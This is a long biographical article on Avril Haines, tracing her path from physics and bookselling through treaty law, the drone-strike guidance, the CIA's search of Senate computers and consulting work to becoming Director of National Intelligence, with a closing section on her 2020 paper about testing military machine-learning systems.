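# Avril Haines: from physics and law to Director of National Intelligence

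## Physics, a bookshop and international law, 1988 to 2010

Avril Haines, born in New York City in 1969, is an American lawyer who led the US intelligence agencies as Director of National Intelligence (DNI) from January 2021 to January 2025, the first woman in the post. She took an unusual route to the job, earning a physics degree, spending most of her twenties on a bookshop, and then doing legal work on treaties and the law of war for years. Since 28 September 2026 she has headed the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank founded in 1910. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) announced her appointment as its eleventh president that June.

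The DNI is the president's principal intelligence adviser and the cabinet-level head of the intelligence community, the 18 government organisations that collect and analyse intelligence. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) is the DNI's staff. Congress created the job in the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of December 2004, because the attacks of 11 September 2001 had exposed how badly the agencies shared information. The idea came from the 9/11 Commission, the national inquiry into the attacks, according to Georgetown Law's *Avril Haines (L’01) Tapped to Serve as Director of National Intelligence* (2020). Before the Act, the director of the CIA also headed the whole community. In the House debate, Representative Ruppersberger of Maryland wanted "one boss to ensure better communication and accountability" (Congressional Record, 2004). The DNI did not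 get full control, however, since the Defense Department kept charge of the National Security Agency and other large intelligence agencies.

The National Security Council (NSC) is the White House body in which the president and senior officials decide foreign and security policy. Its Deputies Committee, made up of second-ranking officials from those officials' departments, prepares decisions for cabinet members and the president. Haines later chaired the committee, which the Carnegie Endowment's *Our Next President* calls the administration's primary forum for crafting foreign and security policy.

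### Chicago and Baltimore

Haines entered the University of Chicago in September 1988 and received a bachelor's degree in physics in June 1992. Men dominated the department. According to a 2013 profile in Newsweek Pakistan, whose biographical details Haines confirmed, a fellow student greeted her on the first day by pointing out that the class was honors physics, and a professor later suggested that her mind might not suit the subject. She did very well in the class. She also worked for a car mechanic near campus, helping to rebuild Subaru engines.

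In 1992 she moved to Baltimore with her future husband, David Davighi, a pilot who had found work there. Accounts differ on whether she then studied physics at Johns Hopkins University. The profile says only that she planned a doctorate there, and Ms. Magazine's *Table for 12, Please* (2021) mentions only a plan to return to school. But the Baltimore Sun, quoted in Shelf Awareness' *Biden's Director of National Intelligence Nominee a Former Bookseller* (2020), reported that she had studied physics at Johns Hopkins by the age of 24. The best guide to the dates of her early career is the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Questionnaire for Completion by Presidential Nominees*, which Haines filled in for her confirmation as DNI. Asked for all her education since high school, she listed only Chicago and Georgetown. She could have enrolled at Johns Hopkins for a few weeks and thought it not worth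 listing, but she hardly had time for more, since she dated the start of her bookshop business to November 1992, five months after she graduated.

The couple bought the shop's building, a bar in the old harbour neighbourhood of Fells Point, at a federal auction after the government had seized it in a drug raid. They paid with a bank loan and the proceeds from selling a small aeroplane. Haines did the wiring and plumbing herself. She named the place Adrian's Book Cafe after her mother, a painter, and hung her mother's pictures on the walls. The stock leaned towards small independent presses, and by the magazine's account she kept the shop open from eight in the morning until one at night, seven days a week. In 1997 the weekly City Paper named it Baltimore's best independent bookshop, and the bank wanted her to turn it into a chain.

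Sources differ on how long she ran the bookshop. The Carnegie Endowment says five years, but her own dates, November 1992 to August 1998, come to nearly six. The Sun put the opening in the mid-1990s. The longer figure may include the months of renovation, but no published account settles this.

By then Haines was spending a lot of time on neighbourhood politics. Fells Point, which had housing projects nearby, was growing richer, and rising prices were pushing out longtime residents. She tried to build links between the merchants and the people in the projects. She was president of the Fells Point Business Association from 1996 to 1998 and sat on the boards of the local preservation society and an empowerment zone, a district that received federal aid to revive its economy. She noticed that the activists who got results tended to be lawyers, so she gave up the shop and went to law school.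 According to Ms. Magazine, she expected a law degree to make her a better activist.

### Georgetown, The Hague and Louisville

She started at Georgetown University Law Center in Washington in August 1998, the month the bookshop business ended, and received her law degree in May 2001. She kept up her Baltimore interests for a while. Her first listed publication, in the summer of 2000, was a report on activism in the mid-Atlantic states for Georgetown's journal of poverty law, and she spent that summer at a Baltimore law firm. But Georgetown also introduced her to international law and human rights, which became her main interests.

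In the summer of 2001 Haines went to The Hague as a research assistant to Thomas Buergenthal, the American judge on the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court that hears disputes between states. In September she moved to the Hague Conference on Private International Law, an intergovernmental organisation in the same city that deals with cross-border legal matters between private parties, and she worked there as a legal officer until July 2002. Member governments were then negotiating a treaty to settle which court should hear a case when, for example, a company in one country sues a customer in another, and whether the customer's country must enforce the judgment. Haines wrote one preparatory paper for them on how the internet complicated the draft, and another on contracts in which the parties choose their court in advance. She also published an article on why it was so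 hard to build an international legal framework for electronic commerce. The work was dry and technical, and closer than human rights law to what she did for most of the next decade, though she did contribute a chapter on Sierra Leone's war crimes tribunal to a 2003 book on accountability for atrocities.

From August 2002 to August 2003, Haines clerked in Louisville, Kentucky, for Judge Danny Boggs of the US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit, one of the regional federal courts just below the Supreme Court. Law clerks research cases and help judges draft opinions. She later cited this service in the judicial branch when she told the Senate Intelligence Committee that she had worked in all three branches of government.

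### Six hundred unreported agreements

Haines joined the State Department's legal office in October 2003 and began in its treaty section. The only way to make a treaty that the US Constitution mentions is for the president to negotiate it and two-thirds of the Senate to consent. Presidents conclude most binding international agreements without that vote, through executive agreements based on an existing statute, an earlier treaty or the president's own constitutional powers. Only about 6 per cent of the international agreements the United States made between the late 1930s and the end of the Obama administration went to the Senate as treaties. Both kinds are equally binding under international law.

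Much of a treaty lawyer's work is keeping this system legal. If a federal science agency wants to share data with a foreign ministry, for example, a State Department bureau has to request authority to negotiate before talks open. A lawyer attaches a memorandum on whether existing law supports the deal or Congress must act, and the treaty office approves the request. The same officials normally approve the text too before anyone signs it. After the agreement takes effect, the treaty office sends Congress the text with a one-page memo giving its title, dates, purpose and legal authority.

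That last step is a legal duty under the Case-Zablocki Act of 1972. Congress passed the act after discovering defence agreements that the executive branch had made without its knowledge, Hollis (2026) explains in *GAO Goes After State (Again) for Treaty Practice*. The secretary of state had 60 days from an agreement's entry into force to send Congress the text. Secret agreements went only to the two foreign affairs committees, under an injunction of secrecy. Other departments, which negotiate many of the agreements, had to send their texts to the State Department within 20 days of signing (U.S. Code, 2004).

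In 2004 the House International Relations Committee learned that more than 600 agreements, some classified and some dating back to 1997, had never reached Congress.

Former government lawyers have since described the problem as neglect, and nobody seems to have hidden the agreements on purpose. Departments forwarded texts late or did not realise that the act covered them. At one point in the early 2000s the treaty office had only two lawyers, and it relied on the memory of long-serving analysts who kept the files. A safeguard also lapsed in 2000, when the president no longer had to give Congress a yearly explanation of every late report. Hollis, who worked in the treaty office more than two decades ago, blames incentives, because officials make careers by negotiating agreements, while reporting them is thankless administration.

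Clearing the backlog required a separate report for each of several hundred agreements. According to a Newsweek Pakistan profile, Haines led the team of lawyers that prepared them, and the team worked long hours for weeks, several times through the night. The claim that she led the team rests on that one profile, which relies heavily on admiring colleagues, and she had been in the department for little more than a year at most. Still, the State Department gave her its Superior Honor Award in 2004, the first of four she received by 2010.

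The profile is less reliable on how the affair began. It says the backlog came to light after news broke of secret agreements with Eastern European countries that let the CIA hold and harshly interrogate terrorism suspects there. But Congress had already legislated on the unreported agreements in December 2004, and the press did not reveal the Eastern European prisons until November 2005. The magazine probably conflated two episodes.

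Congress responded in the same 2004 statute that created the DNI. For three years it withheld money to carry out any agreement that the State Department had not reported within 60 days, and it ordered the department to put published agreements online within 180 days. The department then had to update its regulations to match. Its *Publication, Coordination, and Reporting of International Agreements* (2006) proposed the changes and would also have ended publication of some categories of agreements.

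None of this fixed the underlying problem. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined 311 agreements and similar instruments that the department reported between October 2023 and March 2025. GAO's *International Commitments* (2026) found that nearly a third had reached Congress late. According to Hollis, these were an average of 2.3 months late.

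Haines had proposed her own remedies years earlier, in her 2017 testimony to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, *The President, Congress, and Shared Authority over International Accords*. She wanted the government to publish the legal basis for each agreement and to report significant political commitments as well as binding ones. Amendments that took effect in 2023 made both law. She also wanted some way to hold other agencies to account for reporting their agreements to the State Department and, "perhaps most importantly", more money for the legal office. Accountability is still disputed. The GAO has recommended that agencies periodically confirm that they have handed everything over, but the State Department has resisted, arguing that asking them to attest to their own compliance would be unreasonable and perhaps unlawful. Given how the 600 piled up, Haines and the GAO seem to have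 the stronger argument.

### The law of war, the Senate and the treaty office

Haines's other assignment in these years was in the legal office for political-military affairs, where she worked on the law of war. Also called international humanitarian law, it governs whom armed forces may attack, what weapons they may use, and how they must treat the people they capture. She told the Senate Intelligence Committee that treaties and the law of war took up most of her time as a State Department lawyer. American troops were fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan at the time, so questions about the law of war had practical consequences.

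In December 2006 the department lent her to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee as deputy chief counsel. Joe Biden became chairman the following month, when the new Congress met. She worked on law enforcement, armed conflict, nuclear non-proliferation, intelligence and corruption, and briefed senators on treaties before hearings. She later wrote that the job taught her how discussion between Congress and the executive could produce policies that lasted, because more people across government had a stake in them. The job also brought her into Biden's circle, and she volunteered in Iowa for his 2008 presidential campaign.

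She returned to the State Department in October 2008 as assistant legal adviser for treaty affairs, heading the office she had joined five years earlier. The State Department told officials elsewhere in the government to contact her office immediately if they were unsure whether an arrangement counted as an international agreement. The answer determined whether the reporting law applied.

The Senate was meanwhile approving far fewer treaties. In the 2017 testimony, Haines counted more than 140 between 1995 and 2000, about 23 a year, compared with 21 in total since 2009. She accepted that Congress could not vote on every agreement the country needs, but she worried about losing the Senate route. She had found that foreign governments regard a treaty with Senate consent as more reliable and longer lasting than an executive agreement. Some kinds, such as extradition and tax treaties, have traditionally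 required that consent. Her figures show a steep fall, but on their own they don't establish how much of it came from the Senate blocking treaties and how much from presidents submitting fewer.

Haines left the treaty office in November 2010. According to the dates she gave, she started as a White House lawyer the next month, but Newsweek Pakistan puts the move in 2011.

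## White House lawyer, CIA deputy director and deputy national security adviser, 2010 to 2017

At the White House, Haines was both a deputy counsel to the president and legal adviser to the National Security Council, a post she held until the summer of 2013. The NSC legal adviser tells senior officials which military, intelligence and covert options are lawful before they choose among them, and works through disagreements between lawyers from the Pentagon, the CIA and the State and Justice departments. Her work included the legal requirements for intervening in Syria and secret options for stopping Iran's nuclear programme, according to Newsweek Pakistan, and officials sometimes called her in the middle of the night to ask whether they could lawfully kill a particular suspect with a drone.

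Jeh Johnson, formerly the Defense Department's top lawyer, told the magazine that some government lawyers bring their own ideology into the discussion while others are "enablers", and that Haines was an enabler. He seems to have meant it as praise, though an opponent of drone strikes could easily read it as criticism. Other colleagues thought she was wary of the momentum towards using force, and White House officials credited her with pushing back against covert operations and strikes. Most of her advice is still secret, so outsiders have to judge her mainly by the rules she drafted.

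### Rules for killing terrorism suspects

By 2011 the United States was using drones to kill suspects in countries where it was not fighting a conventional war, such as Yemen. President Obama had personally approved these strikes since taking office, and he now wanted standing rules for them. The rules took more than a year and dozens of drafts to write. Haines spent her days in meetings with the agencies, and many of her evenings with John Brennan, the president's counterterrorism adviser, who oversaw the project. Johnson thought nobody except the president had done more to make it happen.

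The result was the Presidential Policy Guidance of 22 May 2013. The administration published only a summary at the time. In August 2016, it released a redacted 18-page version of the full text under a court order that the American Civil Liberties Union had won in a lawsuit (WFSU, *U.S. Releases Procedures for Approving Strikes Against Terror Suspects*, 2016).

The guidance covered both lethal strikes and capture operations, but only outside the United States and outside "areas of active hostilities". In 2016 the administration counted Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria as such areas, according to the Just Security article *The Presidential Policy Guidance for targeting and capture*. The rules therefore did not apply to the wars in which American aircraft were dropping most of their bombs.

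The White House's *Procedures for Approving Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2013) required an agency that wanted to carry out strikes to first write a plan setting out its objectives, how long its authority would last, the basis in international law and the aircraft or other equipment it might use. Lawyers reviewed the plan, deputies and cabinet members discussed it, and the president decided whether to approve it. If he did, the agency could nominate individuals for killing under the plan.

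A nominee had to be a lawful target whose activities posed a "continuing, imminent threat to U.S. persons". The agency compiled a profile, which had to note gaps and contradictions in the intelligence, and the National Counterterrorism Center wrote its own assessment. The agency's top lawyer sent a legal opinion to the NSC legal adviser, the job Haines held while she was drafting the rules, and both had to consult the Justice Department. The Deputies Committee then considered whether the evidence met the standard, whether something short of killing would reduce the threat, how a strike would affect American interests in the region, and whether the suspect would provide valuable intelligence if captured.

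Even after a name was approved, the agency could fire only if it had near certainty at the time of the operation that the target was present and that the strike would not injure or kill non-combatants. It also had to conclude that capture was not feasible, that the local authorities could not or would not deal with the threat, and that no other reasonable alternative existed. Censors blacked out one further condition. Within 48 hours of a strike, the agency had to report how many combatants it thought it had killed or wounded and what other damage it had done.

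The policy's protection of civilians was stricter than the law of war, which permits an attack expected to kill civilians if the deaths are not excessive compared with the military advantage. But the near-certainty standards applied "absent extraordinary circumstances", and the president could still approve any lawful strike that broke the policy, including one against a person who threatened only another country's citizens. The definition of a non-combatant also excluded anyone the government regarded as a member of an enemy force, so a mistake about who belonged to such a force could make a strike appear to have killed fewer non-combatants than it had.

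### Taking the president out, and putting him back

The project nearly collapsed over Obama's role in the decisions. The CIA and the military disliked such close White House supervision, and some of his aides wanted to distance him from talk of presidential "kill lists". The White House circulated a draft that left him out of decisions on individual strikes and gave that power to the CIA director or the secretary of defense. The State and Justice departments were furious and argued that the president had to supervise operations this sensitive.

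After weeks of argument, Haines brokered a compromise. As Newsweek Pakistan described it in 2013, the president would decide whether to target a suspect when the agencies disagreed, approve lethal operations in any new country, and periodically review the list of targets.

The text released three years later supports most of this. Contested nominations and all nominations of Americans went to the president. He also approved each operational plan, which fits the account of new countries, although redactions hide what area each plan covered. The review of the list appears to differ from the account. Under the published White House procedure, the deputies reviewed the names once a year and sent recommendations to the head of the agency that had nominated them, who made the decision and had an official inform a deputy national security adviser. The president may well have seen the list, but the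 passages on the annual review don't require it.

An agency head could approve the killing of a foreigner without a decision by the president if the relevant cabinet-level officials agreed unanimously and a deputy national security adviser told the president what the agency head intended. This gave the CIA and the Pentagon much of what they had wanted from the earlier draft. The State and Justice departments gained leverage, since a single objection at cabinet level stopped an agency from approving a nomination by itself. An AFP report in The Express Tribune's *Drone strikes* (2016) correctly said that Obama typically had to sign off personally on plans to strike suspects outside war zones, but readers could easily have taken it to mean that he approved every name.

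### Objections to the guidance

The ACLU welcomed the document but still asked where the rules applied, whether Obama had waived them in particular cases, and how such strict standards fitted with the many bystander deaths that witnesses and researchers had reported. The redactions made these questions hard to answer. The group had also long disputed the legal basis for strikes far from any battlefield, where it believed the government could kill only as a last resort against a truly imminent threat. Pairing "imminent" with "continuing" weakens the ordinary meaning of "imminent", because a threat can continue for years without an attack being close.

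In September 2011, while Haines was NSC legal adviser, a US drone strike in Yemen killed Anwar al-Awlaki, an American citizen and al-Qaeda propagandist who had never been tried. The ACLU helped his family sue officials for violating his right to due process, but a judge dismissed the case in 2014. The guidance required the Justice Department to analyse whether killing a particular American would be constitutional and left the decision to the president, with no role for a judge.

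In January 2015, a US strike near the border between Afghanistan and Pakistan killed two hostages held by al-Qaeda, an American and an Italian. Officials had concluded with near certainty that no civilians were there.

The emptywheel blog post *Drone Rule Book Working Thread* (2016) criticized the guidance as "far less valuable than it pretends to be" because it mixed policy with bureaucratic procedure.

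The administration defended the rules as imposing discipline on an existing practice. In its 2013 summary, the White House said the rules would "formalize and strengthen" its process for reviewing strikes. Matt Olsen, a former director of the National Counterterrorism Center, welcomed the later publication of the standards in a statement from Human Rights First, an advocacy group, and argued that public confidence depended on openness. The Trump administration replaced the guidance with looser rules, but even the White House (2017) text acknowledged that the United States often holds itself to higher standards than the law of war requires.

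On paper, the defence is fairly strong, because the rules gave officials several chances to stop a bad strike and made them consider capture. The rules did much less for accountability. Nobody could enforce them in court, the public could not read them for three years, and any president could replace them. Joe Biden replaced them again and informed Congress in the White House's *Notification of a Change to the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2022).

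### An outsider at the CIA

In 2013 the Senate was considering Haines's nomination as the State Department's legal adviser, the head of the office where she had started ten years earlier. Obama then chose her for the CIA instead and withdrew the nomination. Some colleagues advised her against the CIA job, and she had doubts about it herself until Obama persuaded her to take it.

Haines became deputy director of the CIA on 9 August 2013, the first woman to hold the post, which did not require Senate confirmation. She had never worked for the agency and had spent most of her career at the State Department. Many CIA officers saw lawyers as obstacles to operations, but Brennan, by then the CIA's director, trusted her. As his deputy, she could exercise all his powers when he was away, including those over the analysts and the clandestine service.

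Newsweek Pakistan expected Haines's hardest task to be carrying out her own drone policy, which it understood as ending the CIA's drone programme. The policy's published passages on strikes refer only to "operating agencies", without specifying whether the CIA or the military should fly the missions. In January 2021, Senator Jack Reed asked for her view on how the two should divide the work, and she asked to answer in closed session.

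### The search of the Senate's computers

The controversy that followed her longest began five months after she arrived at the CIA. Since 2009, Senate Intelligence Committee staff had been investigating how the CIA had detained and tortured terrorism suspects after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They read millions of unredacted documents at a CIA building, on RDINet, a network the agency owned and ran. They kept their notes and drafts on separate drives, which the CIA had agreed in principle to wall off.

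In late 2013, CIA officers began to suspect that the staff had obtained the Panetta Review, a set of internal summaries of the same documents. Senators have called it highly critical of the interrogation programme, and it reportedly supports the committee's findings, according to Defense One (2015). The CIA considered it privileged and had not cleared it for release to the committee. But a Senate draft contained very similar language, and in November the Senate asked for a copy.

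On about 9 January 2014 CIA personnel searched the network for the files and found them on drives that belonged to the committee's majority staff. Over the next few days they tried to find out whether anyone had opened or printed them. Brennan ordered a halt on the evening of 14 January and proposed a joint inquiry, which the committee declined. The agency's security office kept going, because the official in charge thought the order applied only to the joint inquiry. During this continued work CIA personnel read five emails by a Senate staff member. This chronology comes from the CIA's *Final Report of the Rendition, Detention, and Interrogation Network Agency Accountability Board* (2015).

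The agency also reported the Senate staff to the Justice Department for possible unauthorised access to CIA information.

The CIA's inspector general, its internal watchdog, opened an investigation on 30 January. He looked at possible violations of wiretapping and computer fraud laws, but the Justice Department declined to open a criminal investigation, according to the CIA Office of Inspector General's *Summary of Report* (2014). He concluded that two CIA lawyers and three computer specialists had improperly accessed the Senate drive, and that the specialists had lacked candour in their first interviews. Security officers had also run a keyword search of all the majority staff's emails on the network. He found no factual basis for the complaint against the Senate staff, and found that its author had relied on inaccurate information.

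In August 2014 Brennan convened an accountability board under Evan Bayh, a former Democratic senator, to advise on discipline for the five. The board agreed that reading the emails was "clearly inappropriate", but called it a mistake without malfeasance or bad faith, New Hampshire Public Radio (2015) reported. It recommended no discipline, relying heavily on the lack of any signed agreement about what the CIA could do on the Senate's side of the network. CIA staff had searched there before, sometimes at the request of Senate staff, and everyone who logged in had to click past a warning that the system might be monitored. The lawyer who ordered the first checks had also told colleagues in writing to keep them narrow and stay out of the committee's other files.

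The board's own account contains evidence against that conclusion. In June 2009 the committee's leaders had asked in writing that only CIA computer staff have access to the drive, and that they not share its contents without permission. Leon Panetta, then CIA director, replied that his staff would need access for tasks such as loading documents, which is much more limited than reading emails. In 2010, after the CIA had removed 926 documents from the Senate's side, the White House conceded that the agency should have given notice and agreed that it would not happen again. That promise covered removing documents, not searching for them, but CIA officers should have taken it as a warning to ask first.

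The board's independence was also open to question, because Brennan had convened it and his own instructions were part of what it had to examine. One officer said that Brennan had wanted to be "completely sure" what the documents were and whether anyone had printed them. The board concluded that Brennan had not understood how intrusive the work would be, and that the officer had not realized Brennan wanted nothing intrusive done. Just Security called the board "hand-picked" and said it fit a pattern of CIA managers overriding their inspector general and excusing misconduct.

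Haines accepted a CIA board's recommendation not to punish staff for accessing Senate data after meeting the board, according to Demand Progress' *What Senators Need to Ask DNI Nominee Avril Haines* (2021), a list of questions from a civil liberties group that opposed her confirmation. The CIA (2015) announced the decision on 14 January 2015 without naming her. It attributed the decision to the agency's leadership, in consultation with the Director of National Intelligence, as quoted in East Idaho News' *CIA Board Determines Staffers Shouldn’t Be Punished for Accessing Senate Data* (2015). Senator Dianne Feinstein, who had led the torture investigation, was disappointed that nobody at the CIA would be held accountable.

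Critics often say that Haines overruled the inspector general, and the charge is largely fair. He had found that all five officers improperly accessed the Senate drive. The board treated searches of the Senate's side as commonplace and faulted only the last phase, in which CIA personnel read the emails. Haines accepted the board's advice on discipline. Sparing junior computer staff was defensible, given the confused orders and the missing agreement, but it is harder to see why nobody more senior faced any consequence.

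The question came up again at her confirmation hearing as DNI, when Senator Ron Wyden asked whether she acknowledged that accessing the committee's drives and reading its emails had been wrong. "I do, Sir," she replied, and said she had agreed with Brennan's apology, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's transcript, *Open Hearing* (2021). Her answer dealt with the emails, and Wyden did not press her on the decision to discipline no one. He asked instead about a 2013 CIA recommendation, made in response to the torture report, that accountability reviews should look at managers and systemic failures as well as the people directly involved, and she agreed with it. Senator Tom Cotton later asked whether this meant reopening old cases against officers in the interrogation programme. She replied in the committee's *Responses to Questions for the Record* (2021) that the recommendation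 applied to the future.

### Redacting the torture report

Haines also took part in a separate dispute over how much of the committee's findings the public could read. She was on the team that decided what to redact before publication. The full study ran to about 6,700 pages, of which the committee released 525 in December 2014. Demand Progress placed this work after her decision on the computer search, but it probably came first, because the pages were released a month before the CIA announced that decision.

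Daniel Jones, who had worked on the Senate investigation, described Biden, then vice president, as the administration's most prominent advocate of releasing the report, and Haines's position as "quite the opposite". Jones's view deserves weight because he was close to the negotiations, though he was also a party to them. A deputy director of the CIA had good reason to protect the names of officers and foreign partners. But the CIA also had an obvious interest in softening an account of its own abuses, and too little is known about what Haines argued for in private to tell where she drew the line between the two.

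In 2021 Haines told Senator Martin Heinrich that waterboarding was torture and that the CIA's harsh techniques were unlawful whether or not they worked. She also praised the committee's report for showing that there were better ways to get accurate information.

### Running the Deputies Committee

Haines returned to the White House in January 2015 as principal deputy national security adviser, which made her chair of the Deputies Committee. The chair seeks agreement among the departments and refers unresolved issues to a higher level. The committee also received nominations for drone strikes, under guidance Haines had drafted earlier.

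In July 2016, WikiLeaks published emails stolen from the Democratic National Committee, and intelligence officials came to believe that the Russian government was behind the theft. Haines was among the White House officials who convened meetings on how to respond to Russian interference in the presidential election. The options included economic sanctions and cyberattacks, but retaliating before the vote might have provoked Russia into tampering with voting systems. A forceful public accusation could have looked like an attempt by Obama to help Hillary Clinton, at a time when Donald Trump was already telling supporters that the election was rigged.

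Obama warned President Putin privately in September. The administration publicly blamed Russia on 7 October, but waited until 29 December, seven weeks after the election, to impose its main penalties, which were new sanctions and the expulsion of 35 Russian officials. Critics thought this was far too late. The administration's defenders could point out that the feared attack on voting systems never changed the count, though nobody can show that caution was the reason. Obama made the final decision, and the public record contains much less about what Haines recommended.

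In August 2017, Senate Intelligence Committee staff interviewed her about the interference. At the 2021 hearing, she outlined an approach she had seen in government for deterring cyberattacks by penalizing the attacker, preferably together with allies, and making American systems harder to break into.

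## Columbia, consulting and confirmation, 2017 to January 2021

Haines left the White House when Obama's term ended in January 2017. That September she joined Columbia University, where she became deputy director of Columbia World Projects, a programme that applies academic research to practical problems. It produced reports on decarbonisation, inequality, access to energy, maternal health, cybersecurity and disaster preparedness, which she later listed among her published work. She came to think that many of the most likely threats to the United States were unconventional, and that the intelligence agencies would have to work more with cities, companies and universities.

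That same month, she joined the National Commission on Military, National, and Public Service, which Congress had set up to review draft registration and encourage more Americans to serve. In March 2020 the commission recommended that women be required to register for a possible draft, as men are. Congress came close to adopting the idea in 2021 but dropped it from the final defence bill.

She also belonged to a Carnegie Endowment working group on encryption, years before she led the endowment, and co-chaired the Technology and Intelligence Task Force at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. She gave up the CSIS role and most of her other outside posts in July 2020. In August she became head of national security policy for Joe Biden's presidential transition.

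### Paid consulting

Haines had several paying clients in these years. She consulted for Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to intelligence agencies and the military, from July 2017 to June 2020, according to her questionnaire for the Senate Intelligence Committee. From October 2017 to July 2020 she consulted for WestExec Advisors, a Washington firm co-founded by Michèle Flournoy, a former under secretary of defense. In February 2019 she took on the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, a research centre that does much of its work for the Defense Department, and that arrangement also seems to have ended in July 2020. She also served on the advisory board of Tikehau Capital, a French investment company.

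The public copy of the questionnaire has her income blacked out, and her answers give little detail about what she did for each client. A separate list of her consulting and lecturing clients includes Microsoft, Facebook, Uber, JP Morgan Chase and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. She did not name any of these five among the businesses that paid her directly for consulting, so they were probably WestExec clients or paid her for lectures.

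Her work for Palantir drew the most criticism. In the summer of 2020, around the time she joined Biden's team, the company's name disappeared from her biography at the Brookings Institution, a think tank where she was a fellow. Critics saw this as an attempt to hide her work for a company whose software helped the government track and deport immigrants. Biden's team replied that most of her work for Palantir had been on diversity and inclusion.

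That reply is hard to check and leaves the rest of the work unexplained, though she did disclose the job and its dates to the Senate. The more serious concern was that a DNI oversees the budgets of agencies that buy software like Palantir's. Haines told the committee that she would cut all her business ties and follow the advice of government ethics officials. Biden's ethics rules also barred his appointees for two years from specific matters involving their former clients.

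Senators asked more about WestExec. At her confirmation hearing, Senator John Cornyn pointed out that she had described herself as a contractor in one place and a "principal" in another, which suggested a bigger role and access to the firm's client list. She replied that principal was only a title and that she had worked for the firm less than a day a month on average. She had also offered to hand over three years of tax returns. Senator Mark Warner, the committee's senior Democrat, defended her, saying consulting firms used the word "fairly willy-nilly". When Senator Marco Rubio asked about foreign clients, she said she had none through WestExec and had never consulted for a company on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

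Haines worked less than a day a month for WestExec, but that doesn't rule out a conflict of interest, because such a firm also benefits from having a former deputy director of the CIA on its website.

### Why machine learning is hard to test

On 5 October 2020 WestExec released *Building Trust through Testing*, which Haines wrote with Flournoy and Gabrielle Chefitz, a senior associate at the firm. The paper was about machine learning, in which software learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules written by hand. The three expected machine learning to speed up decisions in battle, analyse very large data sets and defend computer networks. But they thought commanders would not use such systems without good reason to trust them, and that the Pentagon's methods of test and evaluation, validation and verification could not yet provide that reason.

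Verification means checking that a system meets its specification, and validation means checking that it works in real use. For a conventional weapon, engineers write down what it must do and test it under a sample of conditions. They can use physics to predict how it will behave in many of the conditions they didn't test. If a missile flies well at two nearby temperatures, it will very likely fly well at one in between. With ordinary software, they can also read the code and trace a failure to a particular line.

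Neither approach works well for a program that has learned to recognise tanks from thousands of photographs. Nobody wrote a rule for what a tank looks like, so testers have no complete specification to check the program against. The program's behaviour depends on a huge number of numerical settings learned in training, and reading them one by one explains very little. Testers mostly have to show it new examples and count the mistakes.

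Suppose the program makes no mistakes on 1,000 randomly chosen test photographs. A standard statistical rule divides three by the number of photographs, so testers can be 95 per cent confident that the program's true error rate is below about 0.3 per cent. But this only holds if the photographs in the field resemble those in the test. If it snows, or the enemy repaints its vehicles, the error rate could be far higher. Engineers call this brittleness, and it was one of the main problems the paper identified. Another was a shortage of suitable data, which is especially serious for the military because it has few pictures that show what future wars will look like.

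An enemy makes this worse by looking for the rare cases where the system fails. Flournoy said at the launch that "the adversary gets a vote" and might poison the training data or cause the system to malfunction. CSET's *Defense Department Must Modernize to Support Artificial Intelligence Development* records her advice that the Pentagon and the intelligence community invest in red-teaming, in which testers play the enemy and try to break a system before it is used.

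Testers also have to start again after each significant update, because retraining a system on new data can fix one error and introduce others in cases it used to handle correctly. They have to test the larger system around the retrained one too, because a wrong identification can pass to other software or to a soldier who trusts it too much. Ashley Llorens of the Applied Physics Laboratory pointed out at the launch that testing an autonomous vehicle or aircraft can be dangerous, even on a test range.

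### What the authors recommended

The authors made 11 recommendations, according to ITEA (2020), a professional association for testers that published their summary in its journal. Their main organisational proposal was a team drawn from across the armed services and the Pentagon's civilian offices, reporting to the deputy secretary of defense. It would mostly research testing methods but would also assess particular models. CSET's *Former national security leaders want DOD to work more collaboratively* adds that the authors wanted Congress to create new budget powers, because existing rules made it hard for the Pentagon to buy testing tools and studies from private companies.

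They also wanted a testing framework based on risk. Presumably a program that predicts when a lorry needs new brakes would then face lighter checks than one that helps choose targets. They called for more research with industry and universities, and Chefitz suggested learning from how companies use simulation and safety standards, and from self-driving car accidents.

Speed was a large part of the argument. Jane Pinelis, who ran testing at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said that people in the department feared testing would become a bottleneck, and Flournoy worried about losing a technical lead to adversaries. Haines said the standards had to be high, but asked whether the Pentagon could meet them "in a way that actually promotes innovation as opposed to stifling it". The paper argued that better testing would speed up adoption because people would trust the results.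 That seems right for systems that pass. But good testing should also delay or stop some systems that people badly want to use, and a department in a hurry will be tempted to blame the testers.

WestExec had a commercial interest in the subject, since it advised companies that wanted government business, and some of the recommendations would have sent public money to private suppliers. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University research centre, hosted the launch and put the full text on its website. Open Philanthropy, which was on Haines's client list, had provided most of CSET's founding money. The moderator, Richard Danzig, was a senior adviser to the Applied Physics Laboratory, which also employed Llorens and had paid Haines until that summer. Her biography in CSET's *Building Trust Through Testing* covered only her government posts and degrees. It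 should have mentioned her consulting and the transition job she then held.

These ties are a reason to scrutinize the proposals to buy from industry. They weaken the technical argument much less, since people without a stake in WestExec also made it. Jack Shanahan, the first head of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said that the Pentagon "is not well postured yet" to test AI or other software that needs constant updating, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*.

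### What the Pentagon adopted

The Pentagon has slowly taken up much of the advice on methods. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body created by Congress, called for "an entirely new type" of testing. It wanted the armed services to test continuously, from the first requirements to maintenance (quoted in the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems*, 2023). By February 2025 the Pentagon had its own guidebook, the Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025). Under this guidebook, testers start work while developers are still designing a system, and they examine whether users trust the system to the right degree.

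The coordinating team took longer. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, was still asking for a cross-functional body on testing, led by three Pentagon offices, in its *Response to the DOD RFI on Defense Industrial Base Adoption*. In the defence authorisation act of December 2025, Congress ordered the Pentagon to set up a cross-functional team for assessing AI models, more than five years after Haines and her co-authors had proposed one. It is hard to credit them with it, because so many others had asked for something similar by then.

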